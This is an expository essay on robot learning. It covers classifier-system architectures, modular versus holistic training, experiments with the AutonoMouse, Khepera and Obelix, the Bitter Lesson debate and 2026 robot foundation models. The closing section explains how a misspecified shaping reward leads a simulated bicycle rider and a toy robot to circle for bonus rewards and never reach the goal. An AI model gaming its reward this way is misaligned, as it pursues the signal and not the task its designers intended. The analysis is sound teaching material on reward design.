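In a monolithic architecture, one classifier system receives all the sensor readings and chooses every action. In a flat architecture, several classifier systems work in parallel, each on its own behaviour, and no higher-level system learns to choose between them. Either they control different parts of the robot, or a fixed rule combines the actions they propose. In a hierarchical architecture, some classifier systems learn basic behaviours and another, the coordinator, learns when to use each.

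This choice affects the size of the search. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot encodes the direction of the light in 4 bits, the direction of the shelter in 4 bits and the presence of noise in 1 bit. A monolithic learner sees all 9 bits. In the hierarchical robot, the chasing module sees only the light, the hiding module sees the noise and the shelter, and the coordinator gets one bit from each module indicating whether that module proposes a move. Each position in a rule's condition can be 0, 1 or #, so $n$ bits allow $3^n$ possible conditions.

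| Learner | Bits it sees | Input combinations | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 9 | 512 | 19,683 |
| Chasing module | 4 | 16 | 81 |
| Hiding module | 5 | 32 | 243 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 4 | 9 |

The three parts of the hierarchical robot together have 52 input combinations, about a tenth of the monolithic learner's 512. They have 333 possible conditions, about 1/59 as many as the monolithic learner. The gap widens as the designer adds behaviours. If the designer adds a feeding behaviour that needs 5 more bits, the monolithic learner has 16,384 input combinations. The hierarchical robot has 88: 16 for chasing, 32 each for hiding and feeding, and 8 for a coordinator with three inputs.

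Wildcards let the monolithic robot do the whole task with 32 rules: one for each light direction when it is quiet, ignoring the shelter, and one for each shelter direction when it is noisy, ignoring the light. The hierarchical robot needs those 32 plus two more for the coordinator. However, it doesn't have to learn which bits to ignore, because the designer has in effect filled in the wildcards before training starts.

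This saving depends on giving each module only some of the inputs. *Incremental Robot Shaping*, by Urzelai, Floreano, Dorigo and Colombetti, describes modular designs in which a component can have full or partial access to the sensors. If the chasing and hiding modules both received all 9 bits, each would face as large a search as the monolithic learner.

A misplaced wildcard can do lasting harm in a system that ranks rules by average reward. If there is noise a tenth of the time, and each move earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, a rule that makes the robot chase a light on the left whether or not there is noise would average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, not far below a perfect rule's 1. If strengths equal these averages, the rule bids $\beta \times 4/9 \times 0.8$ when the noise sounds, against $\beta \times 5/9 \times 1$ for the correct hiding rule. The robot would go on chasing the light in about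 39 per cent of such cases.

A monolithic learner can make this mistake separately for each of the 16 light directions. In the hierarchical robot, the chasing module never has to learn about noise, so only the coordinator can make the mistake. The coordinator's rules can also be too general, but it has nine conditions to sort through instead of 19,683.

Splitting a task also lets a designer use what is already known about it, and program some parts by hand while the robot learns others, as Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette point out in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*. They describe the interactions between the modules in a two-level Alecsys as pre-programmed, but Dorigo and Colombetti say that the hierarchical architecture requires the robot to learn to coordinate its basic responses. These descriptions can both be right if the designer fixes which modules connect to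 which, and the coordinator learns what to do with those connections.

### Matching the training to the architecture

After choosing an architecture, the designer still has to decide how to train it. In holistic training, the reinforcement program evaluates the robot's behaviour as a whole from the beginning. In modular training, it trains each basic behaviour separately and then the coordination between them. The robot in the example would first practise chasing the light in silence, then running for shelter, and finally choosing between the two. Once the basic modules are good enough, the designer can freeze them (turn off their learning) before training the coordinator.

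According to Shalizi, modular training worked better with an architecture of several specialised learners, and holistic training worked better with a monolithic architecture. The book reports this empirical finding without a quantitative explanation, but the mechanism shows what could go wrong in a mismatch.

In modular training of a monolithic learner, the robot first practises chasing with no noise present, so nothing penalises a rule for ignoring the noise bit. When it moves on to hiding, the rules it learned for chasing still match the input and compete with the new ones. The genetic algorithm also makes room for hiding rules by removing whichever rules are weak at the time, which could include some that chasing will need later. Krueger's network had a similar problem when it lacked separate blocks.

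Holistic training of a hierarchical robot makes it hard to tell which part caused a mistake. Suppose the noise sounds half the time, and the untrained coordinator chooses between the modules at random. When the chasing module turns the robot exactly toward the light, the move earns 1 if it is quiet but −1 if it is noisy, even though the mistake was the coordinator's. Perfect moves by the chasing module therefore earn 0 on average, while wrong ones earn about −1. That difference is enough for the module to learn from, but it is half as large as in separate training, and the reward for any one move depends heavily on chance. The coordinator, in turn, is punished for a correct choice whenever the chosen module makes a wrong move.

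In modular training, the trainer freezes the chasing module while the coordinator practises. If the module kept learning, each wrong choice by the coordinator would also weaken good chasing rules.

The choice between a flat and a hierarchical architecture depends on how the behaviours combine. If the robot has to drive toward a light while its camera follows another object, two modules side by side are enough, since one controls the wheels and the other the camera. Chasing and hiding, however, both need the wheels. If the light is directly to the left and the shelter directly to the right, a fixed rule that averages the two modules' proposals would send the robot straight ahead, toward neither. The robot has to choose one behaviour, so it needs a coordinator above the two modules.

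Modular training requires more work from the person who writes the reinforcement program. That person has to write one set of rewards for each basic behaviour, which Shalizi says is often not too hard, and another for the coordinator. Most of the work is in the coordinator's rewards, because rewards for single decisions have to add up to the right behaviour overall. The program also needs information about which module is acting. If the light and the shelter lie in the same direction, the robot moves the same way whether it is chasing or hiding, so its movement alone doesn't show whether the coordinator chose correctly.

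Dorigo and Colombetti nevertheless advised designers to split complex behaviours as far as they could, as part of a method they named Behavior Analysis and Training. They wanted the robot to learn faster, and they wanted its builders to be able to understand the finished robot at least partly.

### From simulation to the AutonoMouse

Dorigo and Colombetti's group used a small mobile robot, the AutonoMouse, to test whether all this held outside a simulator. Shalizi describes robots with bumpers, sonar and light sensors. Most of the light sensors averaged the brightness over half a circle. The robots learned to follow lights, return home in response to a noise, gather "food" and bring it back, and search for a light behind an obstacle.

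In *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse* (1995), Dorigo asked whether classifier systems could learn quickly enough to control a real robot. To speed them up, he used parallel hardware to shorten computing time, divided the task so that each learner had less to find, and trained the robot so that it needed fewer cycles. After studying all three methods in simulation, he moved to the physical robot, which learned to approach a light under several kinds of signal errors and damage.

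A robot that learns from reward can cope with some kinds of damage because none of its rules depend on what a sensor is supposed to measure. If the wires of the left and right light sensors were swapped, a hand-written controller that turns toward the brighter side would drive away from the light. In a classifier system, the old rules would start to earn punishments, and rules that turn the other way would be strengthened. This works only if the reinforcement program can still detect when the robot approaches the light. If the program used the swapped sensors to tell left from right, it would train the robot to do the wrong thing. Learning also can't restore the information lost when a sensor dies.

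The simulated robots learned better than the real ones, which Shalizi attributes to components that never work quite as they should. Dorigo and Colombetti say that the simulation results carried over smoothly to real robots. These statements are compatible, because the same architecture can perform best in both settings even if every robot does worse in the real one. *A Spiking Neural Learning Classifier System* (2012) summarises the evidence as showing that dividing the behaviour into sub-behaviours improved performance, first in simulation and later on a physical robot.

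Training other machines tested whether the method was specific to small wheeled robots. Patel and Dorigo (1994) used Alecsys to train a robot arm on the light-approaching task that the AutonoMouse had already learned. The arm has more internal degrees of freedom than the AutonoMouse, and its movement limits are asymmetric, so it may be able to make a turn in one direction but not the other. Patel, Colombetti and Dorigo (1995) then applied Alecsys to large-scale movements of an industrial arm, the IBM 7547, in a simple simulation.

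The Virginia Tech thesis *A Distributed Q-learning Classifier System for task decomposition*, written outside the group, also describes a divided classifier system on a mobile robot. It replaced the bucket brigade with Q-learning, partly because the bucket brigade was so complex. Separate modules reduce the space the system has to explore, and experiments on the real robot supported this design. So the approach doesn't depend on the bucket brigade, though the thesis still used classifiers.

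Most of these tasks are easy to divide. For example, "chase the light unless there is a noise" clearly contains two behaviours and a choice between them. The advice to match the architecture to the structure of the task is less useful for a skill like walking, whose parts are not obvious. A designer might learn the structure of such a skill only by seeing which architecture works. Division isn't always necessary either, since Asada and colleagues trained a robot to shoot a ball using a single table of values.

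### Teaching a sequence

The basic classifier system in Alecsys keeps no memory from one time step to the next, but it can still carry out some tasks with several steps. For example, when a robot has to find a puck and then take it to a bin, a sensor in its gripper indicates which half of the task it is in. Colombetti and Dorigo (1994), in *Training Agents to Perform Sequential Behavior*, call this a pseudosequence, because the current sensor readings are enough to select each action. A proper sequence also requires the robot to have some internal state.

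Shuttling between two lamps is an example of a proper sequence. Halfway across, the robot sees the same thing whether it is heading for lamp A or lamp B. A robot without memory has to respond to that view the same way each time, so it can't complete trips in both directions. One bit of memory for the current destination solves the problem, but doubles the number of input combinations, and the robot has to learn when to change the bit. Touretzky and Saksida's simulated learner had a similar difficulty when it had to remember the colour of a light that had gone out.

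Shalizi mentions that the experimenter can set such a memory from outside, which he says "seems, frankly, like cheating", or the classifiers can set it themselves. If the classifiers set it, the reinforcement program may need to account for the robot's internal state, since the same move toward lamp A is right on one trip and wrong on the next.

This is why Colombetti and Dorigo found that trainer and robot often have to communicate. They first added a reinforcement sensor, an input that indicates whether the robot's last move brought a reward or a punishment. Without this sensor, a punishment only weakens some rules, and the robot may repeat the mistake several times before other rules outcompete them. With it, a rule can include the punishment in its condition. In the lamp task, for example, a rule might change the memory bit from A to B if the last move brought a punishment. The robot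 can then correct itself on the next step. Colombetti and Dorigo observed that the sensor did lead to error-recovery rules of this general kind.

These rules need a trainer to supply the signal, so a robot that depends on them will no longer be able to correct itself once the reinforcement program stops.

Colombetti and Dorigo also added a signal in the opposite direction, from the robot to the trainer. Sometimes the robot's behaviour doesn't show whether a move is right. If both lamps are straight ahead, driving forward brings the robot closer to both, whichever one it is heading for. Rewarding the move could then strengthen a rule that had set the wrong destination. If the robot sends its memory bit to the training program, the program can reward the move only when the destination is correct. But whoever writes the program again needs to know more about the inside of the robot, in this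 case what the bit means.

These experiments on communication all took place in simulation, where signals arrive instantly and without errors, and a program can easily track what the robot did and when. A physical robot may still be moving when it receives the program's judgement of its last action.

### Little theory and constant reward

Shalizi warmly recommends the book but finds it light on theory. He considers its method sound advice to divide and conquer, with sensible suggestions for how to divide. The experiments show that some combinations of architecture and training work better than others, but they do not provide a formula for how much faster a given robot will learn.

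Counting input combinations fills part of this gap. It explains why dividing the task should help, and why it should help more as the number of behaviours grows. It doesn't predict training time, which also depends on how often each situation comes up, how well the rules generalise and how much the robot forgets. Dorigo and Colombetti could answer that they were proposing an engineering discipline, and that engineers often use methods that work before there is a full theory. This is a reasonable defence of the method but a weaker defence of the general claim about matching, because without a theory it is hard to say in advance what counts as a match on a new task.

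Some of the advantage of division may also come from the learner's weaknesses. In 1995, Wilson introduced XCS, a classifier system that Bull credits with reviving the field. XCS ranks rules by how accurately they predict reward instead of by how much they earn (their strength). A rule that chases the light regardless of noise predicts its reward badly, so XCS tends to discard it even though its average reward is high. A monolithic XCS learner would therefore avoid some of the mistakes that made division so useful in a strength-based system. It would still have to search all 19,683 conditions in the example, so division should still help, but probably by less.

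The other criticism concerns the frequent rewards. The reinforcement program avoids the credit-assignment problem by evaluating every move as it happens. But a trainer who can evaluate every move may already know most of the solution, so it is unclear how much is left for the robot to learn.

Shalizi argues that writing a program that produces a behaviour is generally much harder than writing one that rewards it. In the light-approaching task, for example, the reinforcement program only has to detect that the light has become brighter. The controller has to find which motor commands make it brighter, for a particular set of wheels and sensors that may be faulty. If someone swaps the wires of the light sensors, the reinforcement program needs no changes because it measures overall brightness, but a hand-made controller would need rewriting.

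This answer works best when progress is visible at each step. If the light is behind an obstacle, the right first move may take the robot into a darker place, and a program that rewards brightness would punish that move. The programmer would have to anticipate the detour and reward it, which requires knowing much more about the solution. Shalizi wonders whether the techniques for teaching sequences could be adapted to delayed rewards. Two years before his review, Caironi and Dorigo (1997) had combined a trainer's immediate rewards with delayed ones in Q-learning.

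## What should the designer build in, and what should the robot learn?

A designer who chooses a robot's sensors or divides its controller into modules has solved part of the task before training begins. Every learning robot starts with some such structure, and each piece of it has a drawback.

A robot with eight distance sensors, each with ten levels, can distinguish a hundred million situations. If the designer reduces each reading to a single bit, near or far, that number falls to 256, and the robot will learn to avoid walls much sooner. But the simplification can also rule out good policies. If "near" means closer than 20 centimetres and the robot also has to stop 10 centimetres from a charger, it gets the same reading at 19 centimetres as at 10, so no rule based on its current readings can stop it in the right place, however long it practises.

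A designer can also be wrong about the task, and the robot can't correct a mistake in a part that doesn't learn. Structure that suits one task may be useless for the next. Bits that record only whether an obstacle is near or far are enough for a robot to avoid walls, but not to judge whether it fits through a doorway.

Evolution has also built biases into how animals learn. In *The Role and Nature of Learning for an Artifact*, Bryson describes an experiment with rats whose drinking water had an odd taste and came with flashing lights or buzzing. Rats that fell ill from the water later avoided only the taste, while rats that got a shock for drinking avoided only the lights and noise. Since poison usually has a taste, this bias spares rats much dangerous experimenting, and it is a disadvantage only where the sign of poison is something like a buzzer.

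Bryson, writing about Cog, a humanoid robot then under construction at MIT, used "learning" to mean any process that gives a robot a new behaviour, including the work of its engineers. Hardware and fixed software are "provided" learning, narrow adjustments such as calibrating a sensor are "required" learning, and general methods that add new skills are "open" learning. As Bryson notes, it is hard for engineers to decide beforehand which kind of learning should produce each behaviour, though it is easy to see which mechanism does what in a finished robot.

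### Knowledge at a middle level

In 1996, Simon Perkins and Gillian Hayes, of Edinburgh's Mobile Robotics Research Group, proposed a principle for deciding what to design and what to leave to learning. They observed that many successful robots already combined hand engineering with learning or evolution, but in ad hoc ways. In their version of shaping, people supply medium-level knowledge, such as how to divide a task, and learning finds the low-level implementation.

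For a robot that carries pucks to a bin, the designer might specify that it should find a puck, grip it and then look for the bin, and might add that pucks tend to lie along walls. The robot would learn how fast to turn each wheel for a given pattern of sensor readings. The Mobile Robotics Research Group compared this to programming in a high-level language, where a programmer writes what the program should do and a compiler turns it into instructions for the machine. Similarly, the designer shouldn't have to know about network weights or connections, and the learner doesn't have to produce a solution that people can understand. The group differed on this last point from Dorigo and Colombetti, who wanted a robot's builders to understand at least part of the solution.

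Comparing learning to a compiler makes it seem a little more reliable than it is. A working compiler translates every valid program correctly, whereas a learning algorithm may find a poor solution or none. The proposal also depends on the person dividing the task in a way that suits the robot. "Approach the puck, then grip it" is a natural division for someone with good eyes, but a robot whose camera loses sight of the puck at close range may do better with a single continuous movement. Urzelai and colleagues mention work by Stefano Nolfi suggesting that modules that emerge during evolution can outperform hand-designed ones.

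Perkins and Hayes also needed an unusual learner that could acquire sub-behaviours and then combine them into larger behaviours without explicit directions from a person, so they developed a neural version of a classifier system.

### The order of decisions

Dorigo and Colombetti's method, Behavior Analysis and Training (BAT), is more specific about who decides what, and when. As Urzelai and colleagues describe it, the designer takes five steps:

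1. Describe the robot, its environment and the target behaviour. The environment matters because "avoid obstacles" means one thing in an office and another among clusters of small objects.
2. Break the target behaviour down into basic behaviours. Grasping may be basic in one project and a long sequence in another, and only experience tells a designer where to stop.
3. Add and test any sensors or moving parts that the basic behaviours turn out to need.
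4. Build the modules and the connections between them, programming some and training others. For the trained parts, choose between holistic and modular training, and write the reinforcement program.
5. Assess the result. If the behaviour is wrong, find out whether the robot failed to learn its lesson or learned the wrong lesson well.

Learning starts only at the fourth step, after people have settled the task, its parts and the robot's senses. The fifth step is easy to underrate. A robot that learned badly may need more practice or a better algorithm, but if the reinforcement program rewarded the wrong thing, more practice will make the robot's behavior worse.

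Urzelai and colleagues think a designer should know why a robot needs to learn. Learning can save development work, deal with conditions that nobody could describe in advance, or let the robot adapt later. But it takes a long time and may never converge if the search space is very large. For some behaviours it is uneconomical or even dangerous. If the designer already knows how to do something, it is often better to program it.

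### A robot with evolved connections

Urzelai and colleagues put this into practice in 1998 with a Khepera, a round, two-wheeled robot 55 millimetres across. It had to keep moving around a 40 by 60 centimetre arena, avoid the walls, and recharge at a metal bar under a light bulb. They later added a gripper and a second task: picking up small objects and dropping them outside the arena.

Each module produced a motor command and an activation level, and at every step the module with the highest activation controlled the robot. A small neural network in each module computed the module's activation from the sensors and the other modules' activations. This let the designers program a movement by hand without specifying when the robot should use it.

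| Module | Programmed by hand | Learned within the module |
|---|---|---|
| Wander | Drive straight ahead | Nothing |
| Obstacle avoidance | Nothing beyond a choice of four movements | Which movement to make for each sensor pattern |
| Light following | Turn toward the brightest direction | Nothing |
| Recharge | Stand still until the battery is full | Nothing |
| Object gripping | Approach, lower the gripper, back up, close, lift | How to tell an object from a wall |
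| Object releasing | Approach, lower the gripper, let go | How to tell a wall from an object |

The trainer was a program in every case. For obstacle avoidance, the program gave the robot a reward of 1 when its proximity readings fell and −1 when they rose. The designers also built into the learning rule their guess that the opposite of a punished action was probably right. When a left turn brings the robot closer to a wall, turning right is a sensible correction. But when the robot drives straight at a wall, the rule pushes it toward reversing, even if a turn would be better.

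A genetic algorithm found the connections between the modules. It stored the strength of each connection, and the weights of each activation network, as 4-bit numbers in a long string. It began with 100 random strings. Each one controlled the physical robot for up to 300 actions, and for each action a program added a score of

$$\Phi = \Delta V\,(1-i), \qquad \Delta V = \frac{|v_{\text{left}} + v_{\text{right}}|}{2\,v_{\text{max}}},$$

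where $v_{\text{left}}$ and $v_{\text{right}}$ are the wheel speeds, $v_{\text{max}}$ is the top speed, and $i$ is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, between 0 and 1. A robot that spins on the spot scores 0, because its wheel speeds cancel out. One that drives straight at full speed, far from any wall, scores 1.

The formula doesn't include the battery, but a full charge lasted about 200 actions, so a robot that recharged could keep scoring after the others had stopped. Without recharging, the highest possible total was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 25 generations, the best controllers scored above 0.7 and coordinated all four modules properly. The full 40 generations took about two days, and nobody had to touch the robot.

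When the team added the gripper, they froze the connections that had already evolved and evolved only the new ones. The early controllers would have pushed all the objects against the walls, where the robot couldn't pick them up, and a person would have had to keep moving them back. So the program fed the robot recorded sensor patterns, as if it had met an object. After about 15 more generations, the best controllers could do the whole job. In a test with eight real objects, one of these controllers gripped and released five.

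The team then replaced the 10-millimetre-wide objects with 25-millimetre ones. At first the robot confused some of them with walls. But a light sensor between the gripper's jaws detected whether there was anything to grasp, and the gripping module used this signal to readjust itself without further evolution. It could adapt because its designers had left the recognition of objects to learning instead of programming a fixed size, which somebody would have had to change.

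Urzelai and colleagues report that, with some knowledge of the task built in, the robot adapted almost ten times as fast as in earlier experiments that evolved a controller from scratch. They gave each run a single score, so no one had to write rewards for each decision by the coordinator, which Dorigo and Colombetti's work had required, but the algorithm needed thousands of runs. They trained the modules and connections together, which Dorigo and Colombetti's comparisons had suggested was the weaker choice for a modular robot. Holistic training evidently can work for such a robot, but the experiment had no modular run for comparison, so it doesn't show which is better.

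### Learning from raw sensors

After dividing the task, the designer still has to decide what each part should learn from. In 1991, Mahadevan and Connell at IBM trained a robot called Obelix to push boxes, using its sensor readings almost directly. Eight sonars each supplied two bits, one for objects 9 to 18 inches away and one for 18 to 30 inches. Another bit showed whether something was touching the robot's front, and a final bit showed whether it was stuck. These 18 bits give 262,144 states. With five actions (forward, and a small or large turn to either side), a full Q-table would have 1,310,720 entries.

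A training run had only 2,000 steps, so Obelix could visit less than 1 per cent of the possible states, even if it never saw the same one twice. It therefore had to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. In one version, the program reduced 18 bits to 9 by merging neighbouring sonar bits, then treated two states as similar if they differed in only one or two minor bits. It gave the touch and stuck bits so much weight that it never treated states that differed in either as similar. In the other version, the program used statistics to group states into clusters with similar values.

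The robot learned how to carry out three behaviours: finding a box, pushing it, and getting free when stuck. The designers decided when each behaviour applied and ranked them, with getting free first, then pushing, then finding. The pushing behaviour stayed in control for five steps after the robot lost contact with the box, because otherwise the robot would never get to practise regaining contact.

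Each behaviour had its own reward. The modular robot earned 3 for driving forward until a front sonar detected something close, 1 for each step of pushing, and 1 for getting free. A monolithic learner earned 1 for pushing and 0 for everything else. With the clustering method, the modular robot spent 72 of 2,000 steps pushing a box, and the monolithic learner spent 35. With the other method, they spent 65 and 27.

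Mahadevan and Connell conclude that the modular architecture was at least twice as good. But the modular robot also received more frequent rewards, and people had told it when to use each behaviour, so the architecture doesn't explain the whole difference. Even the modular robot pushed boxes only 3.6 per cent of the time, partly because sonar detects boxes poorly. Results for the separate behaviours were better. Some of the learned ones beat a hand-written program, though the box finder did not. Random movement was quite a good way of getting unstuck.

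### Learning over a map of places

Konidaris and Hayes's puck-gathering robot also had many sensors, but it didn't learn directly from their readings. They argue that raw readings are usually the wrong level of description for a robot, because most are irrelevant to the task and every extra bit doubles the number of states. Their example is Obelix, which needed hand-made categories and clustering even with only 18 bits.

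Their robot, Dangerous Beans, was another Khepera, with a camera that captured a single line of 64 grey pixels. Hand-written behaviours made it follow walls and classify what was beside it as a left wall, a right wall, a corridor or open space. When it reached a new wall or corridor, it added a place to its map, and it linked places it visited one after the other. The map layer closely copied one that Maja Mataric and Rodney Brooks had built in 1990.

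Reinforcement learning then had much less to learn. In the first arena, the finished map had 17 places with 32 links between them. At each place the robot could turn left, turn right or go straight at either end of the wall, so there were at most six actions per place and 102 values to learn for each of its drives.

| | Box-pusher | Forager |
|---|---|---|
| State | 18 sensor bits | A wall or corridor on the robot's map |
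| Number of states | 262,144 | 17 in the first arena |
| Actions per state | 5 | At most 6 |
| Values in a full table | 1,310,720 | At most 102 per drive |
| Supplied by people | Three behaviours, their rewards, conditions and priorities | Wall following, recognition of places, map-building, three drives |
| Learned | How to carry out each behaviour | The map, and where to turn |
| Length of a run | 2,000 steps | 10 cycles of foraging, exploring and returning home |

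The forager also updated its values while it drove. A move between walls takes seconds and an update takes a tiny fraction of that, but standard Q-learning makes only one update per move. Konidaris and Hayes had the robot record which places followed each turn and the average reward it had received, and use this record to update values across the whole map continuously. The values settled before the robot reached its next decision.

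They compared this method with standard Q-learning on the same kind of map in three arenas. In the first two, they also compared it with turning at random. A program gave the robot a reward of 200 for seeing a puck and −1 for roughly every second without seeing one, with similar rewards for getting home.

In the first arena, both learners had reliable routes by the fifth cycle. In the second, the researchers removed a puck after the fifth cycle. The continuous learner had recovered by the ninth, but standard Q-learning ended up little better at finding a puck than choosing turns at random. The third arena required five correct decisions in a row. The continuous learner consistently found a short path by the sixth cycle, while standard Q-learning never did so reliably. Results for the first two arenas are averages over seven runs, and those for the third are averages over five.

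Both learners used a map, so the experiment shows the benefit of continuous updates but not of the map. Nobody ran a robot in these arenas that learned from its raw sensor bits. Still, using 102 values instead of more than a million is a strong case for the map, at least for navigation, though a map wouldn't have helped Obelix keep a box from rotating.

Konidaris and Hayes admit that getting everything working took a great deal of engineering. They used walls that ran in only two directions, rounded off the sharp corners with cardboard, and restarted runs in which the robot lost track of its position. They warn that building the map layer may be harder than the learning problem it simplifies. The map layer also excludes some solutions. Because the robot can turn only at the end of a wall, it can't learn a shortcut that leaves the wall halfway along.

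The robot can also learn its own representation. Provost (2007) observed that reinforcement learning on real robots still depended on people to choose useful features and divide up the task. His thesis presents a method in which a robot with little prior knowledge explores, learns features from its own sensor data, and uses them to make its tasks effectively shorter.

### Does built-in knowledge lose in the end?

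Richard Sutton, who devised TD($\lambda$), thinks researchers should stop building in what they know. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation win in the long run, by a large margin. Built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later it holds progress back, and a method based on search or learning overtakes it as computation gets cheaper. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, and speech recognition and computer vision have similar histories.

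Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle. In practice, he says, time spent on one is taken from the other, and methods full of human knowledge become too complicated to benefit from more computation. He would build in only methods of discovery and let the machine discover everything else, including ideas as basic as space and objects. On this view, the forager's walls and corridors bring only a short-term gain.

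A week later Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied that learning systems still rely on human ingenuity, but in different places. Networks that label images work well because people designed their first layers to recognise an object anywhere in the frame. People also choose the rest of the network and the training regime, and prepare the data, whose labels encode what they want the system to learn. Brooks calls ignoring this work "sleight of hand". He also objects to how much money and power these systems require. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20.

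These replies don't fully answer Sutton's argument. He could accept that people design networks and still hold that they should build in as little knowledge of the task as possible. But Brooks is right that a fair comparison has to count all the human work.

A chess program can play against itself, so more computation gives it more experience, but no amount of computation makes a real robot practise faster. In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimates the resulting shortage of robot data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of robot data, with video and matching motor commands, amounted to about one year.

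Goldberg argues that simulation works well for walking and flying but not for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Internet video is plentiful, but recovering precise three-dimensional movements from it is very hard. He therefore recommends combining learning with conventional engineering, such as motion planning and feedback control, to get useful robots into service soon, and then using the data they collect at work to improve them. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years this way, while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages.

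Goldberg agrees with Sutton that general learning will eventually overtake engineering, and asks when. According to The Robot Report, a companion article by researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarises a heated debate between roboticists who would collect more data and those who would rely on engineering.

The figure of 100,000 years is less alarming than it sounds because it assumes that robots need as much data as language models and that collection continues at one year of data per year. If the amount collected doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in 17 years.

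### What large robot models have changed

Results from 2026 support Sutton more than Goldberg's editorial would suggest. In November, NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, a world action model that predicts both the robot's next movements and what the camera will see as a result. Videos of people contain no motor commands, but they show what happens next, so the model can learn from them without anyone first recovering exact hand movements. Yi (易, 2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that the model trained on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots. As the amount of human video grew, the model's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

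All of this comes to about 50 years of data, a two-thousandth of Goldberg's 100,000 years, but it was enough for the model to learn new tasks quickly. On 50 tasks the robot had never performed, it succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts without a demonstration. In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) reports success rates of 71 per cent after one demonstration per task and 95 per cent after five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time.

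Other systems provide similar evidence. Praxis-1, a model from the video company Runway, learns mainly from third-person video, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026). 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026) describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When the researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot laid the banana flat against the table and swept with it. A designer who had built in a module for using a brush would probably not have planned for this substitution.

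Models that were not made for robots can now control them. Claude Fable 5.2, a general model from Anthropic, scored 64.9 per cent on a set of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, above most specialised robot models. Its predecessor scored 27.6 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8 per cent of the tasks in another simulated test and beat several specialised models, but it took 18.56 seconds on average to choose each action. The small version of GR00T 2, which runs on a computer inside a humanoid robot, takes 124 milliseconds, so GPT-6 Astra was about 150 times slower. Speed is therefore still a reason to build a specialised system for a situated robot. Brooks's worry that trained networks would need too much power to run on board looks less serious than it did in 2019.

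The same results also offer some support for Brooks and Goldberg's view. NVIDIA added a second layer above GR00T 2, a reasoning model that plans the task, checks progress and uses other tools when something goes wrong. In a test of assembling three kinds of toys, the robot succeeded in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts with this layer, and in 71 to 84 without it. People chose this division of labour, which resembles Dorigo and Colombetti's coordinator above its basic behaviours. But both layers are learned models, and some of the improvement may come simply from the chance to recover after a mistake.

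Designers of these systems still decide a good deal by hand:

- They choose and filter the data. The company Meituan trained its robot model on 15,060 hours of filtered robot movements from 12 kinds of robot, as Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) reports.
- They set the order of training. Meituan used three stages, moving from discrete action symbols to continuous control and then to practice in the real world, where people corrected the robot's mistakes.
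- They choose what the model predicts, such as movements alone or movements and images together.
- They divide control into layers. *GR00T N1* (2025), an earlier NVIDIA model, already had a fixed two-part design, and the small version of GR00T 2 passes its predictions to a separate, faster controller for the whole body.
- They adapt the model to each new body. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* lists easy transfer between very different robots as an open problem.

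Little on this list is specific to one task. Mahadevan and Connell had to define what a box looks like on sonar, and Konidaris and Hayes had to define what counts as a place. The designers of GR00T 2 make their choices once, and each new task then takes a few demonstrations. So Brooks is right that the human work has moved, but it now goes into choices that many tasks can share, which is a large part of what Sutton recommended.

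Less has changed for work that depends on touch, precise force or quick reactions. Yi says such work still needs a lot of engineering, and neither GR00T 2 nor Fable 5.2 has yet been shown to run reliably for long periods in a complicated factory. Goldberg recommends conventional engineering to get that kind of reliability, but only for the next few years. Sutton's prediction has no date, so a robot that needs engineering today isn't evidence against it.

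## When do shaping rewards teach the wrong behaviour?

A shaping reward is knowledge that a designer builds in before training, and a robot learns from a mistake in it as readily as from a good hint. The best-known mistake appears in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which describes training a simulated rider to balance and then to ride to a goal. In the first experiments, the trainer, a program the researchers had written, rewarded the rider for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away.

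The rider learned to circle near the start, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to the account quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). The learning algorithm had worked correctly, but the reward was wrong because the rider collected rewards on each lap while heading toward the goal and received no penalty for heading away.

### Why circling pays

A task with three places is enough to reproduce the problem. A robot starts at A and can drive to B. From B, it can drive back to A or on to the goal, where the attempt ends. Reaching the goal earns a task reward of 4. To encourage progress, the designer adds a shaping reward of 1 for each move from A to B, and nothing for moving back. The discount factor is 0.9.

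A robot that drives straight to the goal collects $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. One that shuttles between A and B forever collects the bonus on every second step:

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.81} \approx 5.26$$

The best policy under this reward therefore never reaches the goal, and further practice won't help.

A smaller bonus would be harmless. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling earns more than going to the goal only if the bonus is above about 0.84. With 0.99 the limit drops to about 0.08, because rewards from later laps count for more. A robot that maximised only its next reward would never circle, since at B going to the goal earns 4 and turning back earns 0. Only a learner that adds up rewards over time can fall into the loop, and this can also happen when the reward is a person's live praise.

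A penalty of 1 for moving back reduces the incentive to circle but doesn't remove it, because the penalty comes one step after the bonus and the robot discounts it to 0.9. Each lap still gives a net reward of 0.1, and circling forever gives a total discounted reward of about 0.53.

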